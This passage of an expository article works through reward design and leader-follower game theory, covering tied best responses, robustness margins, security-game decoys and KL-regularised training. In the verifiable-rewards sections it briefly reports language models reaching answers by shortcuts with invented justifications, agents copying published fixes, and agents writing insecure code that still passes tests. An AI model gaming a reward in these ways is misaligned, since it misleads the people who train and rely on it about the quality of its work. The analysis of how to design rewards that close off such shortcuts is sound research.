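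In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) discusses the same remedy for language models trained by reinforcement learning. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a model that finds the answer through a shortcut and invents a justification can earn as much as one that reasons soundly. Xu argues that small additional rewards, such as a bonus for correct formatting or a penalty for length, can break such ties. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, that answers have at most 1,000 words, and that each word reduces the reward by 0.0001. The penalty is never more than 0.1, so every correct answer earns more than every incorrect one, and the shortest correct answer earns the most.

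The shortest correct answer may still contain an invented justification. To favour sound reasoning, the designer would have to reward soundness itself, which is much harder to check than length or format.

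## Whether ties are rare

Some ties are hard to break, but an optimist may still think that ties hardly matter because exact ties almost never occur. A random bonus between 0 and 5 equals exactly 1 with probability zero. The same is true of larger tasks in which the agent has finitely many deterministic policies. Apart from unbreakable ties, two of these policies earn the same only for rewards on a flat boundary, and finitely many such boundaries take up no volume in the space of rewards. A random reward therefore almost surely produces no other ties.

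Critics reply that designers search for the best reward rather than pick one at random, and that this search tends to end at a tie.

### Cutting the bonus

In the running example, the designer gains by lowering any bonus above 1, as long as the agent still strictly prefers G. The smallest bonus that makes G a best response is 1, which is also the only bonus that ties G with B.

The argument applies to any designer who loses by paying more. If the agent strictly prefers the wanted policy, a small enough cut in the payment keeps that preference and saves money, so the original payment was not optimal.

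An optimal reward must therefore leave the agent indifferent between the intended policy and another, unless the designer is already offering as little reward as the rules allow. The other policy is normally worse for the designer, who would otherwise reduce the reward and accept that policy instead.

The contract example from the second section shows this when the principal pays the agent a fixed share of the revenue. Ordinary work costs the agent 1 and brings in 4 on average, while hard work costs 2 and brings in 6. With a share of s, the agent earns 4s − 1 from ordinary work, 6s − 2 from hard work and 0 from doing nothing. It switches from doing nothing to ordinary work at s = 1/4, and from ordinary to hard work at s = 1/2. As Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen explain, the principal's payoff falls steadily as s rises between these points, so the lowest share that induces an action is the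 one at which the agent switches to it.

| Agent's share | Agent's best actions | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | nothing or ordinary work | 0 or 3 |
| 0.3 | ordinary work | 2.8 |
| 1/2 | ordinary or hard work | 2 or 3 |
| 0.6 | hard work | 2.4 |

The highest payoff that any share can bring the principal is 3, and both shares that can bring it are ties.

In *The Query Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) construct an extreme case. The agent can combine any of n costly actions, and the principal chooses one payment for success. The agent switches from one combination to another at 2ⁿ − 1 different payments, all of which are optimal for the principal if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. With ten actions, the agent is indifferent at 1,023 optimal payments. The probability that a random payment equals any of them is still zero.

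The argument fails when the reward costs the designer nothing, but such a designer may still end up at a tie by accident. In numerical experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the standard method for computing bonuses could return an allocation whose value depended on how the agent broke ties. The method accepts any allocation with the highest optimistic value, whether it lies exactly at a tie or safely beyond one.

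### Pure or unstable

Bulinski and colleagues proved a related result for finite games in which the leader may randomise. They call an optimistic leader's best commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that gives the leader less. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is either pure (one action played for certain) or mixed and unstable.

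A pure optimum can still be unstable if some of the follower's fixed payoffs are equal. If the follower's payoffs also come from a continuous distribution, such ties have probability zero, so the optimal commitment is almost surely either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

Their smallest example has two actions for each player. The follower earns 1 by answering Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and 0 otherwise. Bulinski and his co-authors write the leader's payoffs as letters, and the numbers below are one possible draw. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

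| Leader's action | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader plays Top with probability p, the follower earns p from Left and 1 − p from Right. When p is below 1/2, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. When p is above 1/2, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 1 − p. At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3 if the follower plays Right and 0.5 if the follower plays Left. The optimistic leader chooses the mixed strategy p = 1/2, which is unstable.

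If the leader's payoff of 4 were 1 instead, the leader would get 2 − p for p below 1/2 and would do best to play Bottom every time. This optimum is pure, and it is stable because the follower strictly prefers Right against Bottom.

Let a and b be the leader's payoffs from Top against Left and Right, and c and d its payoffs from Bottom. The tie at p = 1/2 is harmless only if a + c = b + d, which has probability zero when the payoffs come from a continuous distribution. The theorem does not specify how often the optimal commitment is mixed. In the example, if the leader's four payoffs are independent and uniform over the same range, the optimal commitment is p = 1/2 with probability 19/48, or about 40%.

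### Why the optimum lies where responses meet

The proof divides the leader's commitments into flat-sided regions, one for each of the follower's replies, similar to the regions of rewards in the fourth section. In the example, the commitments form a line from p = 0 to p = 1. The region for Right runs from 0 to 1/2, and the region for Left runs from 1/2 to 1.

Within a region, the leader's payoff is linear in the leader's probabilities, so it is highest at a corner. There are finitely many corners, and they depend only on the follower's payoffs. The probability that two corners give the leader exactly the same payoff is zero, so the optimum is almost surely unique.

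A mixed commitment lies between two other commitments, so the leader can move away from it in two opposite directions. If the commitment is a corner of a region, at least one of these moves must leave the region, however small the move is, because a corner cannot lie between two other points of the same region. Another reply then becomes optimal. That reply is also optimal at the corner, because a reply that is optimal just beyond a boundary is also optimal on it. The follower is therefore indifferent at every mixed optimum, and random leader payoffs almost surely make the tie harmful. A pure commitment can avoid this because it is a corner of the whole set of commitments and need not touch another region.

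Bulinski and colleagues also bound the probability that the harm is small. They draw the leader's payoffs uniformly from −W to W and compare the leader's payoffs under the follower's optimal replies that are best and worst for the leader. The probability that the optimum is mixed and these two payoffs differ by at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W, where the constant depends only on how many actions each player has.

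In the two-by-two example, the difference is half the gap between a + c and b + d. Once three of the payoffs are fixed, the difference is at most Δ only if the fourth falls within a window of width 4Δ. The fourth payoff's range has width 2W, so the probability of this is at most 2Δ/W. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a mixed optimum with a difference of 0.01 or less occurs in at most 2% of games. Many games have a pure optimum, so this bound does not make a large loss likely overall.

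### A safe payoff but a fragile commitment

This is consistent with the generic-value theorem, by which an optimistic and a pessimistic leader have the same value in almost every game. In the example above, both values are 3. A leader who plays Top with probability 0.49 gets 2.98 under any tie-breaking rule, and one who plays it with probability 0.499 gets 2.998, so the leader can get as close to 3 as it likes. But the only commitment that can give the leader exactly 3 gives it 0.5 if the follower breaks the tie against it.

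Even with p = 0.499, a follower that ignores a difference of 0.002 in its own payoff may still play Left.

The instability theorem applies to finite games in which the leader can commit to a mixture. A reward designer usually sets amounts rather than probabilities, and the environment fixes many of the payoffs, so the theorem does not prove that optimal rewards are almost always mixed or tied. It applies to reward design only through the argument about cutting payments. In the running example, the designer's payoff of 10 − x falls linearly as the bonus x rises, so it is highest at the smallest bonus that makes the agent play G, where B is also optimal for the agent.

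The theorem applies more directly to patrols, where the defender does commit to a mixture. Guo and colleagues say that ties arise regularly in security games. An efficient plan avoids guarding any target more than necessary, which tends to make several targets equally attractive to the attacker. In one of their examples, a single guard can protect any one of four targets. The best plan guards one target 1/5 of the time and each of the other three 4/15 of the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent among all four.

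### When the follower sees only a sample

The follower may not know the leader's exact probabilities. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower that watches the leader act N times and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

In one of their examples, the leader plays its first action with probability p. The follower gives the leader a payoff of p if it believes that p is at most 1/2, and −p otherwise. An optimistic leader chooses p = 1/2 and expects to get 1/2. But if the follower estimates p from an odd number of observed actions, there is a 1/2 probability that more than half of them are the first action. The leader is then equally likely to get 1/2 or −1/2, so its average payoff is 0, however large the number of observations. With an even number, the average is above 0 because the observed frequency may be exactly 1/2,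 but it approaches 0 as the number of observations grows.

Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this kind of loss persists in every game where the leader has two actions, its optimal commitment is mixed and its payoff jumps at that commitment. The leader's average payoff stays below the optimistic value, and the gap does not shrink to zero as the number of observations N grows. More observations make the follower's errors smaller, but at a tie even a tiny error can change its reply. The leader avoids this loss with a pure commitment, because every observation shows the same action, and in zero-sum games, because a follower that misjudges the commitment can only hurt itself and help the leader.

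The leader can remedy this by moving its commitment away from the boundary by more than the typical sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. In the example, a leader that chooses p = 0.4 and is observed 101 times has about a 2% chance of appearing to be above 1/2, and its average payoff is about 0.38. With 10,001 observations, it can choose p = 0.485 and get about 0.48.

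Muthukumar and Sahai checked whether their examples were unusual by generating random security games in which the defender could guard one of five targets. The standard optimal commitment did badly on average, even when the attacker had many observations, because it was usually on a boundary between the attacker's best replies. The adjusted commitments did much better, and their shortfall from the optimistic value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

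A reward designer faces the same problem if the agent has to estimate the reward from experience. Suppose the designer in the running example pays a bonus of 2 with probability 0.5 each time the agent plays G. The average bonus is 1, but after an odd number of trials the agent underestimates it half the time and chooses B, so the designer gets 4.5 on average instead of 9. If the designer raises the probability to 0.6, an agent with 101 trials chooses B only about 2% of the time, and the designer gets about 8.6. A fixed bonus of 1 avoids the sampling error, but the agent is still indifferent between G and B.

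### Rewards with only two values

Pass-or-fail rewards create ties even if the designer does not optimise anything. Developers often train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the model's expected reward is then the total probability that it gives a passing answer. If three answers pass, a model that always gives the first earns the same as one that gives each of them a third of the time. The optimist's argument from probability does not apply here, because it assumes that rewards can vary continuously.

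Bulinski and colleagues show how reducing payoffs to pass or fail can create a tie that the leader cannot repair. In the two-by-two game above, add 1 to everything the follower earns when the leader plays Bottom. The follower's preferences do not change, since the addition is the same for both replies. Now suppose that the follower cares only about whether it earns at least 1:

| Leader's action | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
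|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, pass | 4, fail |
| Bottom | 1, pass | 2, pass |

Left always passes, while Right fails whenever the leader plays Top. If the leader plays Top with any positive probability, the follower strictly prefers Left, and the leader gets less than 1. If the leader always plays Bottom, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2 if the follower picks Right and 1 if it picks Left. The optimistic leader chooses Bottom, but no nearby commitment makes the follower strictly prefer Right, so the optimum is unstable even though it is pure. This is possible because the follower's payoffs no longer come from a continuous distribution. The optimistic value has fallen from 3 to 2.

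Training on software tasks gives a current example. An agent edits a program to fix a reported fault, and automatic tests determine whether its reward is 1 or 0. Two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward even if one has a security flaw that the tests do not cover. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen models and found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark based on real software projects. If the reward depended only on whether the code worked, those programs would earn as much as secure ones.

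The tests also don't measure how the agent found its solution. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reports that one of its agents retrieved existing solutions in about 4% of its attempts at training tasks. An agent that copies a published fix and passes the tests earns the same reward as one that works out the fix itself.

Designers can break some of these ties by adding tests. A security test would exclude programs with the flaws it detects, but the programs that pass every test would still all earn 1.

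In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead add a small reward that ranks attempts with the same test result. Common training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so without the extra reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. The model being trained produces the ranking by judging which attempt in a pair is better. Like the length penalty in the previous section, the extra reward is too small to lift a failing attempt above a passing one.

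The method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, from 32.1% to 34.7%. In those runs, the extra reward ranked only the failing attempts and left the passing ones tied. Ranking the passing attempts as well did not produce a higher success rate. But that rate measures only whether the code passes the tests, so ranking the passing attempts could have improved the code in other ways without raising the rate.

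## What a margin costs and what it protects against

In the running example, the designer loses 0.01 for each 0.01 by which the agent prefers G. A margin can cause a much larger loss in other games, because the leader may have to move far from its favourite commitment to make the follower prefer the wanted reply even slightly.

### The inducibility gap

Gan and colleagues found an upper limit on this loss for finite games in which the leader can randomise. They scale both players' payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. For each of the follower's replies, they find the largest amount by which the leader can make it better for the follower than every other reply. The smallest of these amounts is the game's inducibility gap, Δ. If Δ is 0.2, the leader can choose any reply and make it at least 0.2 better for the follower than every alternative.

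Let S be the leader's payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and suppose that the follower may pick any reply that costs it less than δ. If δ is smaller than Δ, then

best robust payoff ≥ S − δ/Δ

The proof uses the same blend as the generic-value theorem, but specifies the proportions. Let j be the reply that the optimistic leader wants, and let τ be a commitment against which j leads by at least Δ. The leader plays τ with probability δ/Δ and its optimistic commitment the rest of the time. Against the optimistic commitment, j is at least as good for the follower as any other reply, so against the blend j leads by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, which leaves only j. The leader's payoff from τ cannot be negative, so it gets at least (1 − δ/Δ)S. Since S is at most 1, this is at most δ/Δ less than S.

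In the inspection game from the second section, both players' payoffs span 10 units, so dividing by 10 puts them on the right scale. Under constant inspection, the inspectee gains 9 by complying instead of cheating, or 0.9 after scaling. With no inspection, the inspectee gains 1 by cheating, or 0.1 after scaling. Δ is the smaller of the two scaled gains, 0.1. If the inspectee ignores losses below 0.01, the bound on the inspector's loss is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The inspector actually loses only 0.001, because raising the inspection rate from 10% to 11% is enough to make the inspectee comply.

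The bound is loose here for two reasons. The proof needs only the lead of the wanted reply, which is 0.9, and using that figure lowers the bound to about 0.011. The proof also allows for the leader getting nothing from playing τ, whereas inspecting someone who complies lowers the inspector's payoff by only a tenth of the scale.

In other games the bound is exact. One case of an example from Gan and colleagues has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

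| Leader's action | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns something only from Top, which leaves the follower indifferent. If the leader plays Bottom with probability q, the follower gets q more from Left than from the other reply, and the leader gets 1 − q. A tolerance of δ therefore lowers the leader's payoff by exactly δ, and Δ is 1. Suppose instead that Middle and Bottom each give the follower 0.6 for one reply and 0.4 for the other. Δ falls to 0.2, and the leader has to play Bottom five times as often to give Left the same advantage. A tolerance of 0.01 then lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05, and a tolerance of 0.1 lowers it by half.

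When the follower's tolerance exceeds Δ, the leader's payoff can fall in steps. In another of their games, each player has five actions, and both get 0 unless their actions match. In one version, the five matches give the leader 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the follower 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1. Δ is 0.01. Up to that tolerance, the leader can play its first action and get 1. Just above it, the follower may respond to the first action with any of its own, so the leader switches to its second action and gets 0.8, a fifth less. The leader's payoff drops to 0.6 when the tolerance passes 0.02, and so on.

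### When the gap is zero

If Δ is zero, there may be no τ to blend in. In the simplest example of an unbreakable tie, the leader has one action and the follower has two replies, each worth 1 to the follower. One reply gives the leader 1 and the other gives 0, so S is 1, but the robust payoff is 0 for every tolerance, however small.

The gap Δ is the smallest lead across all replies, including ones the leader doesn't need, so a zero gap does no harm if it comes from one of those replies. The leader can still get arbitrarily close to the optimistic payoff as long as some commitment makes the wanted reply strictly best.

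A negative gap means that some reply is never a best response. An optimistic leader can remove that reply from the game, but a leader who allows for the follower's mistakes cannot. For example, if an unwanted reply always earns the follower 0.005 less than the wanted one, a follower with a tolerance of 0.01 may still choose it, whatever the leader commits to.

Where the leader cannot create a lead, it can still look for a commitment under which the follower's likely mistakes do little damage. Gan and colleagues give a game with three leader actions in which the follower's first two replies always earn it the same:

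| Leader's action | Leader's payoff from reply 1 | From reply 2 | From reply 3 | Cost of reply 3 to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

An optimistic leader plays the first action and may get only 1/4. A leader who guards against every reply, including ones that would hurt the follower badly, plays the third and also gets 1/4. A leader who guards only against replies that lower the follower's payoff by less than 1/2 plays the second and is guaranteed 1/2.

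### An agent that mixes its policies

The bound applies to a follower that picks a single reply. As the running example showed, an agent that can randomise may do more damage with the same tolerance δ. A lead of g lowers the designer's payoff by g, and the agent's occasional use of B lowers it by about another 9δ/g. The total loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, at g = 3√δ, which guarantees the designer (3 − √δ)².

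| Tolerance δ | Best lead, agent picks one policy | Guarantee | Best lead, agent may randomise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.99 | 0.3 | 8.41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 8.9999 | 0.03 | 8.94 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 8.999999 | 0.003 | 8.994 |

Cutting the tolerance a hundredfold reduces the designer's loss a hundredfold in the first case but only about tenfold in the second.

The same square root appears in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024), where a principal faces an agent that learns over many rounds. Lin and Chen measure the agent's mistakes by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best fixed response throughout. The average regret per round corresponds to δ. A principal who keeps the same strategy in every round, and knows only an upper limit on the regret, can get within a constant multiple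 of √δ of its optimistic payoff. The result covers contracts and Stackelberg games, provided that the agent has no private information. Lin and Chen also construct a case in which no strategy can guarantee a loss of a smaller order. They explain that the agent can take an action that is worse for it by √δ, with probability √δ. This lowers the agent's average payoff by only δ, but the principal may lose everything with probability √δ.

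Suppose the agent in the running example plays 10,000 rounds with a total regret of at most 100, so δ = 0.01. At a bonus of 1.01, the agent loses 0.01 each time it plays B, so it could play B in all 10,000 rounds. At a bonus of 1.3, it loses 0.3 each time, so it can play B at most 333 times, and the designer averages at least 8.41 per round.

Mistakes in the designer's favour are worth much less. With a tolerance just above 0.01, the agent might play G at a bonus of 0.99, which gives the designer 9.01. Lin and Chen prove that the gain is at most proportional to δ if the agent would gain little by replacing every use of one action with another, which is a stricter standard of learning. A principal who varies its strategy over time can do much better than its optimistic payoff against some agents that meet only the weaker standard.

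The trade-off in the running example exists because the designer pays for the bonus. If G is worth 10 to the designer whatever the bonus, and bonuses can go up to 5, the designer should offer 5. G then leads by 4, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can play B at most once in 400 rounds, and the designer is guaranteed 9.975. Wu and colleagues prove a general version for Markov decision processes, where the designer has a budget but does not count spending as a loss. Let v be the designer's optimistic payoff, and suppose the bonuses achieve v with a positive margin. Let b be the difference, under those bonuses, between the agent's reward from an optimal policy and its reward from the best non-optimal deterministic policy. The designer then gets at least (1 − δ/b)v from an agent with tolerance δ, even if the agent randomises.

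### Noise instead of the worst case

An agent may also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the designer's interests. Wu and colleagues model such an agent as one that maximises its reward plus a small premium for acting unpredictably. The noise level sets the size of the premium. In a single choice between G and B, this agent plays B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(g / noise level))

which shrinks very quickly as the lead grows. At a noise level of 0.01, a bonus of exactly 1 brings the designer 4.5 on average, since the agent picks each policy half the time. A bonus of 1.01 brings 6.57 and a bonus of 1.07 brings 8.92, which is close to the best the designer can do. A lead of about seven times the noise level is therefore enough here, whereas the worst-case agent with a tolerance of 0.01 called for a lead of 0.3.

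For larger tasks, Wu and colleagues bound the fraction of its payoff that the designer can lose by

2 × noise level × ln(number of actions) / (b(1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. The bound is cautious. In the single choice above, with γ = 0 and a lead of 0.07, it allows a loss of 20%, and the agent's mistakes actually cost about 0.1%.

### Why the best robust commitment is hard to compute

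A leader who wants the follower to prefer one reply by a margin of δ can use the optimist's linear programs with one change. In the program for reply j, j must earn the follower at least δ more than each alternative, rather than at least as much. If δ is below Δ, the blend in the proof above satisfies these constraints for the optimist's reply. The best result is therefore within δ/Δ of the optimistic payoff, and so at least that close to the best robust payoff.

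The true robust optimum may leave the follower several nearly optimal replies, and the hard part of finding it is deciding which replies those should be. Gan and colleagues prove that approximating the best robust payoff to within 1/(2n) is NP-hard, where n is the number of replies.

Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide, given 3k people and a list of possible teams of three, whether k of those teams can include everyone exactly once. In the game, the leader spreads its probability over the teams. If the teams that include some person have a combined probability well below 1/k, the follower may choose a reply that gives the leader nothing. But if the leader gives a team more than a negligible probability, another reply comes within the follower's tolerance, and that reply gives the leader a payoff of only that team's probability. To do well, the leader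 must therefore either leave a team almost unused or play it with a probability of about 1/k, which amounts to choosing whether to include each team. With six people, the leader can get 1/2 if two teams cover everyone, and little more than 1/4 if no such pair exists.

The exact method from the fourth section, which solves a linear program for each region, still works for small games. It needs 28,160 programs if the follower has ten replies and about 250 billion if it has thirty. Gan and colleagues also give an approximate method that searches a grid of commitments, and its running time grows more slowly with the size of the game. But with ten actions on each side and an accuracy of 0.1, the grid has about 140 trillion points, so the exact method is more practical at that size.

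### Finding the widest margin

A Markov decision process usually has too many policies to list, so Wu and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

They first solve the ordinary optimistic problem to find v, the designer's best payoff. A second program then looks for bonuses x, a behaviour m and the largest number c that meet three conditions:

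1. The bonuses are not negative and stay within the budget.
2. The behaviour m gives the designer v.
3. m remains optimal for the agent when any single bonus rises or falls by c.

The third condition is the difficult one to write down. The program assigns each state a value, the most reward the agent can still collect from there. An action's shortfall is how much less than that value the agent gets by taking the action and then behaving optimally. The behaviour m is optimal exactly when, for every action in every state, either the agent does not use the action or its shortfall is zero. A variable that is 0 or 1 can record which. With three bonus states there are six altered rewards to check, each with its own state values, and the same m has to be optimal under all six.

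If the largest c is 0, no bonuses that achieve v have a margin. Otherwise, the program returns the bonuses with the widest margin. Spending within the budget doesn't reduce this designer's payoff, so adding the margin doesn't lower its predicted payoff.

Wu and colleagues found the largest possible margin c by binary search, checking one value at a time, rather than having the solver maximize c directly. The search usually took 10 to 20 checks. On a MacBook Air, each check took between 0.2 and 354 seconds for a six-by-six grid and between 1.9 and 85 seconds for a ten-by-ten grid, so the smaller grid sometimes took longer. The slowest checks were of margins just above the largest possible one.

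### Three tests

A set of tests compared the widest-margin bonuses with those from the standard optimistic program. In each test, an attacker looks for real targets worth 1 each, and a defender divides a budget of 4 among decoys. The defender is rewarded when the attacker reaches a decoy.

Two of the tests use grids, in which the attacker moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. The smaller grid has two decoys and the larger has three. The third test is an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take through a computer network, with one real target and two decoys.

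The near-worst case in the table is the defender's lowest payoff when the attacker may choose any policy, including a random one, that gives the attacker a payoff within 0.001 of its maximum. The noisy attacker has a noise level of 0.01.

| Test | Predicted payoff | Widest margin | Near-worst case, standard bonuses | Near-worst case, widest margin | Noisy attacker, standard bonuses | Noisy attacker, widest margin |
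|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.087 | 0.107 | 0.379 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.061 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 1.333 | 0.247 | 0.654 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

In the attack graph, the standard program put a bonus of 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other, leaving most of the budget unspent. The widest-margin bonuses were 2.667 and 1.333, which used the whole budget. As the attacker's tolerance shrank, the near-worst payoff settled at 0.248 with the standard bonuses, compared with 0.655 with the widest-margin bonuses. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from policies that are tied or nearly tied with the one the defender wants.

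On the smaller grid, by contrast, the two sets of bonuses are similar, at 1.946 and 1.774 for the standard program and 2.122 and 1.869 with the margin. With a tolerance of one ten-millionth, the standard bonuses still secured 0.398 of the predicted 0.433. The much larger fall to 0.107 comes from policies that are very slightly worse for the attacker, so a designer who considered only exact ties would have missed most of the risk.

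The margin solution's payoff in that grid also fell, from 0.433 to 0.425 at a tolerance of 0.0001 and to 0.379 at a tolerance of 0.001. Given the (1 − δ/b)v guarantee, these losses mean that the attacker's runner-up policy must be within about 0.006 of the best one in total reward. The margin in bonuses is larger, at 0.087, but the attacker does not always collect them.

The larger grid showed little difference on either measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the standard bonuses there may already have had a margin, but the solver wasn't precise enough for them to tell. Each of the three tests used only one of the answers that the standard program could have returned. The comparison shows how bad an arbitrary answer can be, but there were too few tests to estimate how often this happens.

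In both grids, a margin did not protect the defender from a very noisy attacker. At a noise level of 0.1, the defender earned only about 0.001 with the widest-margin bonuses. A defender who knew the noise level and planned for it could do no better in the smaller grid, but earned 0.194 in the larger one. In the attack graph, where the margin was much wider, the defender earned 0.583 with the widest-margin bonuses and 0.407 with the standard ones, while a defender who knew the noise level earned 0.620.

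### How estimation error should set the margin

A margin also has to cover the designer's mistakes about what the agent wants. Wu and colleagues prove that bonuses with a margin of c still bring the predicted payoff even if the agent misperceives them, as long as the errors add up to less than c. In the attack graph, the attacker could misjudge the two decoys by a total of 1.3. In the smaller grid, errors of 0.05 on one decoy and 0.04 on the other would be too large for the guarantee. The guarantee covers only errors about the bonuses. If the defender is wrong about what the real targets are worth to the attacker, it needs a margin in the larger space of all rewards.

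Gan and colleagues give a rule in terms of the agent's total reward. If the designer's estimate of each reply's value to the agent is wrong by at most ε, and the agent's tolerance is δ, the designer should plan for a tolerance of δ + 2ε.

Suppose both numbers are 0.01 in the running example. The designer sets the bonus so that G appears to lead by 0.03. The true lead is then between 0.01 and 0.05, which is always enough for an agent that picks one policy outright. The designer gets between 8.95 and 8.99. For an agent that randomises, the same rule would start from a tolerance of 0.03 and require an apparent lead of about 0.52.

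Better estimates allow a smaller margin, but they can take many trials. If the reward from a single trial varies over a range of width 1, the designer needs about 22,000 trials of each policy to be 95% sure that both averages are within 0.01 of their true values. Halving the error takes four times as many trials.

Without a margin, more data may not help the designer, just as it did not help the follower in the previous section. A designer who sets the bonus at the estimated tie between the two policies will leave B slightly ahead about half the time, however small the estimation error.

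Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, study a leader who must choose from a fixed list of actions and learns both players' payoffs from noisy samples. They prove that for any number of samples and any method of using them, there is a game with two actions per player in which, with probability at least 1/3, the leader falls short of its best payoff by at least 1/2.

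In one such game, the leader has two actions. The safe action always gives it 1/2, while the risky one gives it 1 if the follower plays Left and 0 if it plays Right. The follower prefers one of these replies, but by too little for the samples to reveal which. The leader loses 1/2 if it plays safe when the follower prefers Left, or takes the risk when the follower prefers Right. It cannot adjust its strategy slightly, because it has only two actions and cannot mix them. Bai and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the follower's best reply to every action beats the alternatives by some fixed amount, since the leader then only needs estimates precise enough to detect that gap.

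A leader who can randomise can create the lead for itself. Gan and colleagues prove that if Δ is positive, such a leader can learn a commitment whose payoff falls short of the optimistic one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the estimation error. If the follower's tolerance is below Δ, the leader's shortfall from the best robust payoff can shrink as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples, and in the hardest games no faster. If the tolerance is Δ or more, there are again games in which the leader loses 1/2 with probability at least 1/3, however many samples it takes.

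The software that computes the reward adds further error, because solvers accept answers that only approximately satisfy their constraints. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) constructs a problem in which the follower has exactly one best reply to each of the leader's decisions, but other replies are almost as good. Six of the follower's variables form a chain in which each must be at least the square of the one before. The first is very close to 1/2, so the last can be as small as (1/2)³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This last variable is the weight the follower gives to the part of its reply that affects the leader.

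A solver with the common tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can treat the weight as zero, which leaves the follower indifferent. If the leader's two decisions can each range from 1 to 10, the true best payoff is 9, but with the weight at zero an optimistic leader computes 20 and a pessimistic one computes −2. Widening the ranges makes both errors larger at the same tolerance. A designer who relies on computed best responses therefore needs to check how much better the best response is than the alternatives, as well as whether it is unique.

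## Which of several equally rewarded policies an AI agent chooses

A designer can plan for the worst tied policy without expecting the agent to choose it. In *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2019) stress that the two standard assumptions, that followers break ties in the leader's favor or against it, are not predictions of what followers will do. A leader who computes both equilibria learns the most and the least it can get, however the followers break ties. Only the pessimistic value is guaranteed whether the followers are friendly or hostile.

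A designer who can add a margin at little loss hardly needs to predict which policy the agent will choose. The prediction matters when the designer cannot break the tie, for instance because the bonus in the running example is capped at 1. If the agent then plays G with probability p, the designer gets 9p on average. If the designer could instead do the work itself and get 5 for certain, relying on the agent is better only when p is above 5/9. An optimist would rely on the agent anyway by assuming that p is 1, while a pessimist would do the work by assuming that p is 0.

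### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often use the drift penalty from the first section, which compares a language model with a reference model, usually the same model before that stage of training. The agent then maximises

average reward − β × average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the agent gives response y, π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, and both averages are over the agent's own responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

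*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging, ln π(y) equals ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Therefore

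π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

and, for the two policies of the running example,

odds of G against B = reference odds × exp((R(G) − R(B))/β)

At a tie, the exponent is 0, so the trained agent keeps the reference model's odds for any β. Suppose the reference model plays G four times as often as B. With a bonus of 1, the two are tied, so the trained agent does the same and the designer gets 7.2 on average, between the pessimistic value of 0 and the optimistic value of 9. With a bonus of 1.3 and β = 0.1, G's reward is 0.3 higher than B's, which multiplies the odds of G by e³, or about 20. The odds rise to about 80 to 1, and the designer gets 8.59 on average, roughly the most it can get from this agent.

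If the reference model instead plays B four times as often as G, the designer gets only 1.8 when the two policies' rewards are tied. Giving G a reward lead of 0.3 raises the odds to 5 to 1 in its favor, and reaching 80 to 1 takes a lead of about 0.58. If the reference model plays G and B equally often, the agent behaves like the noisy one in the previous section. A designer can estimate the reference model's odds before training by sampling its responses.

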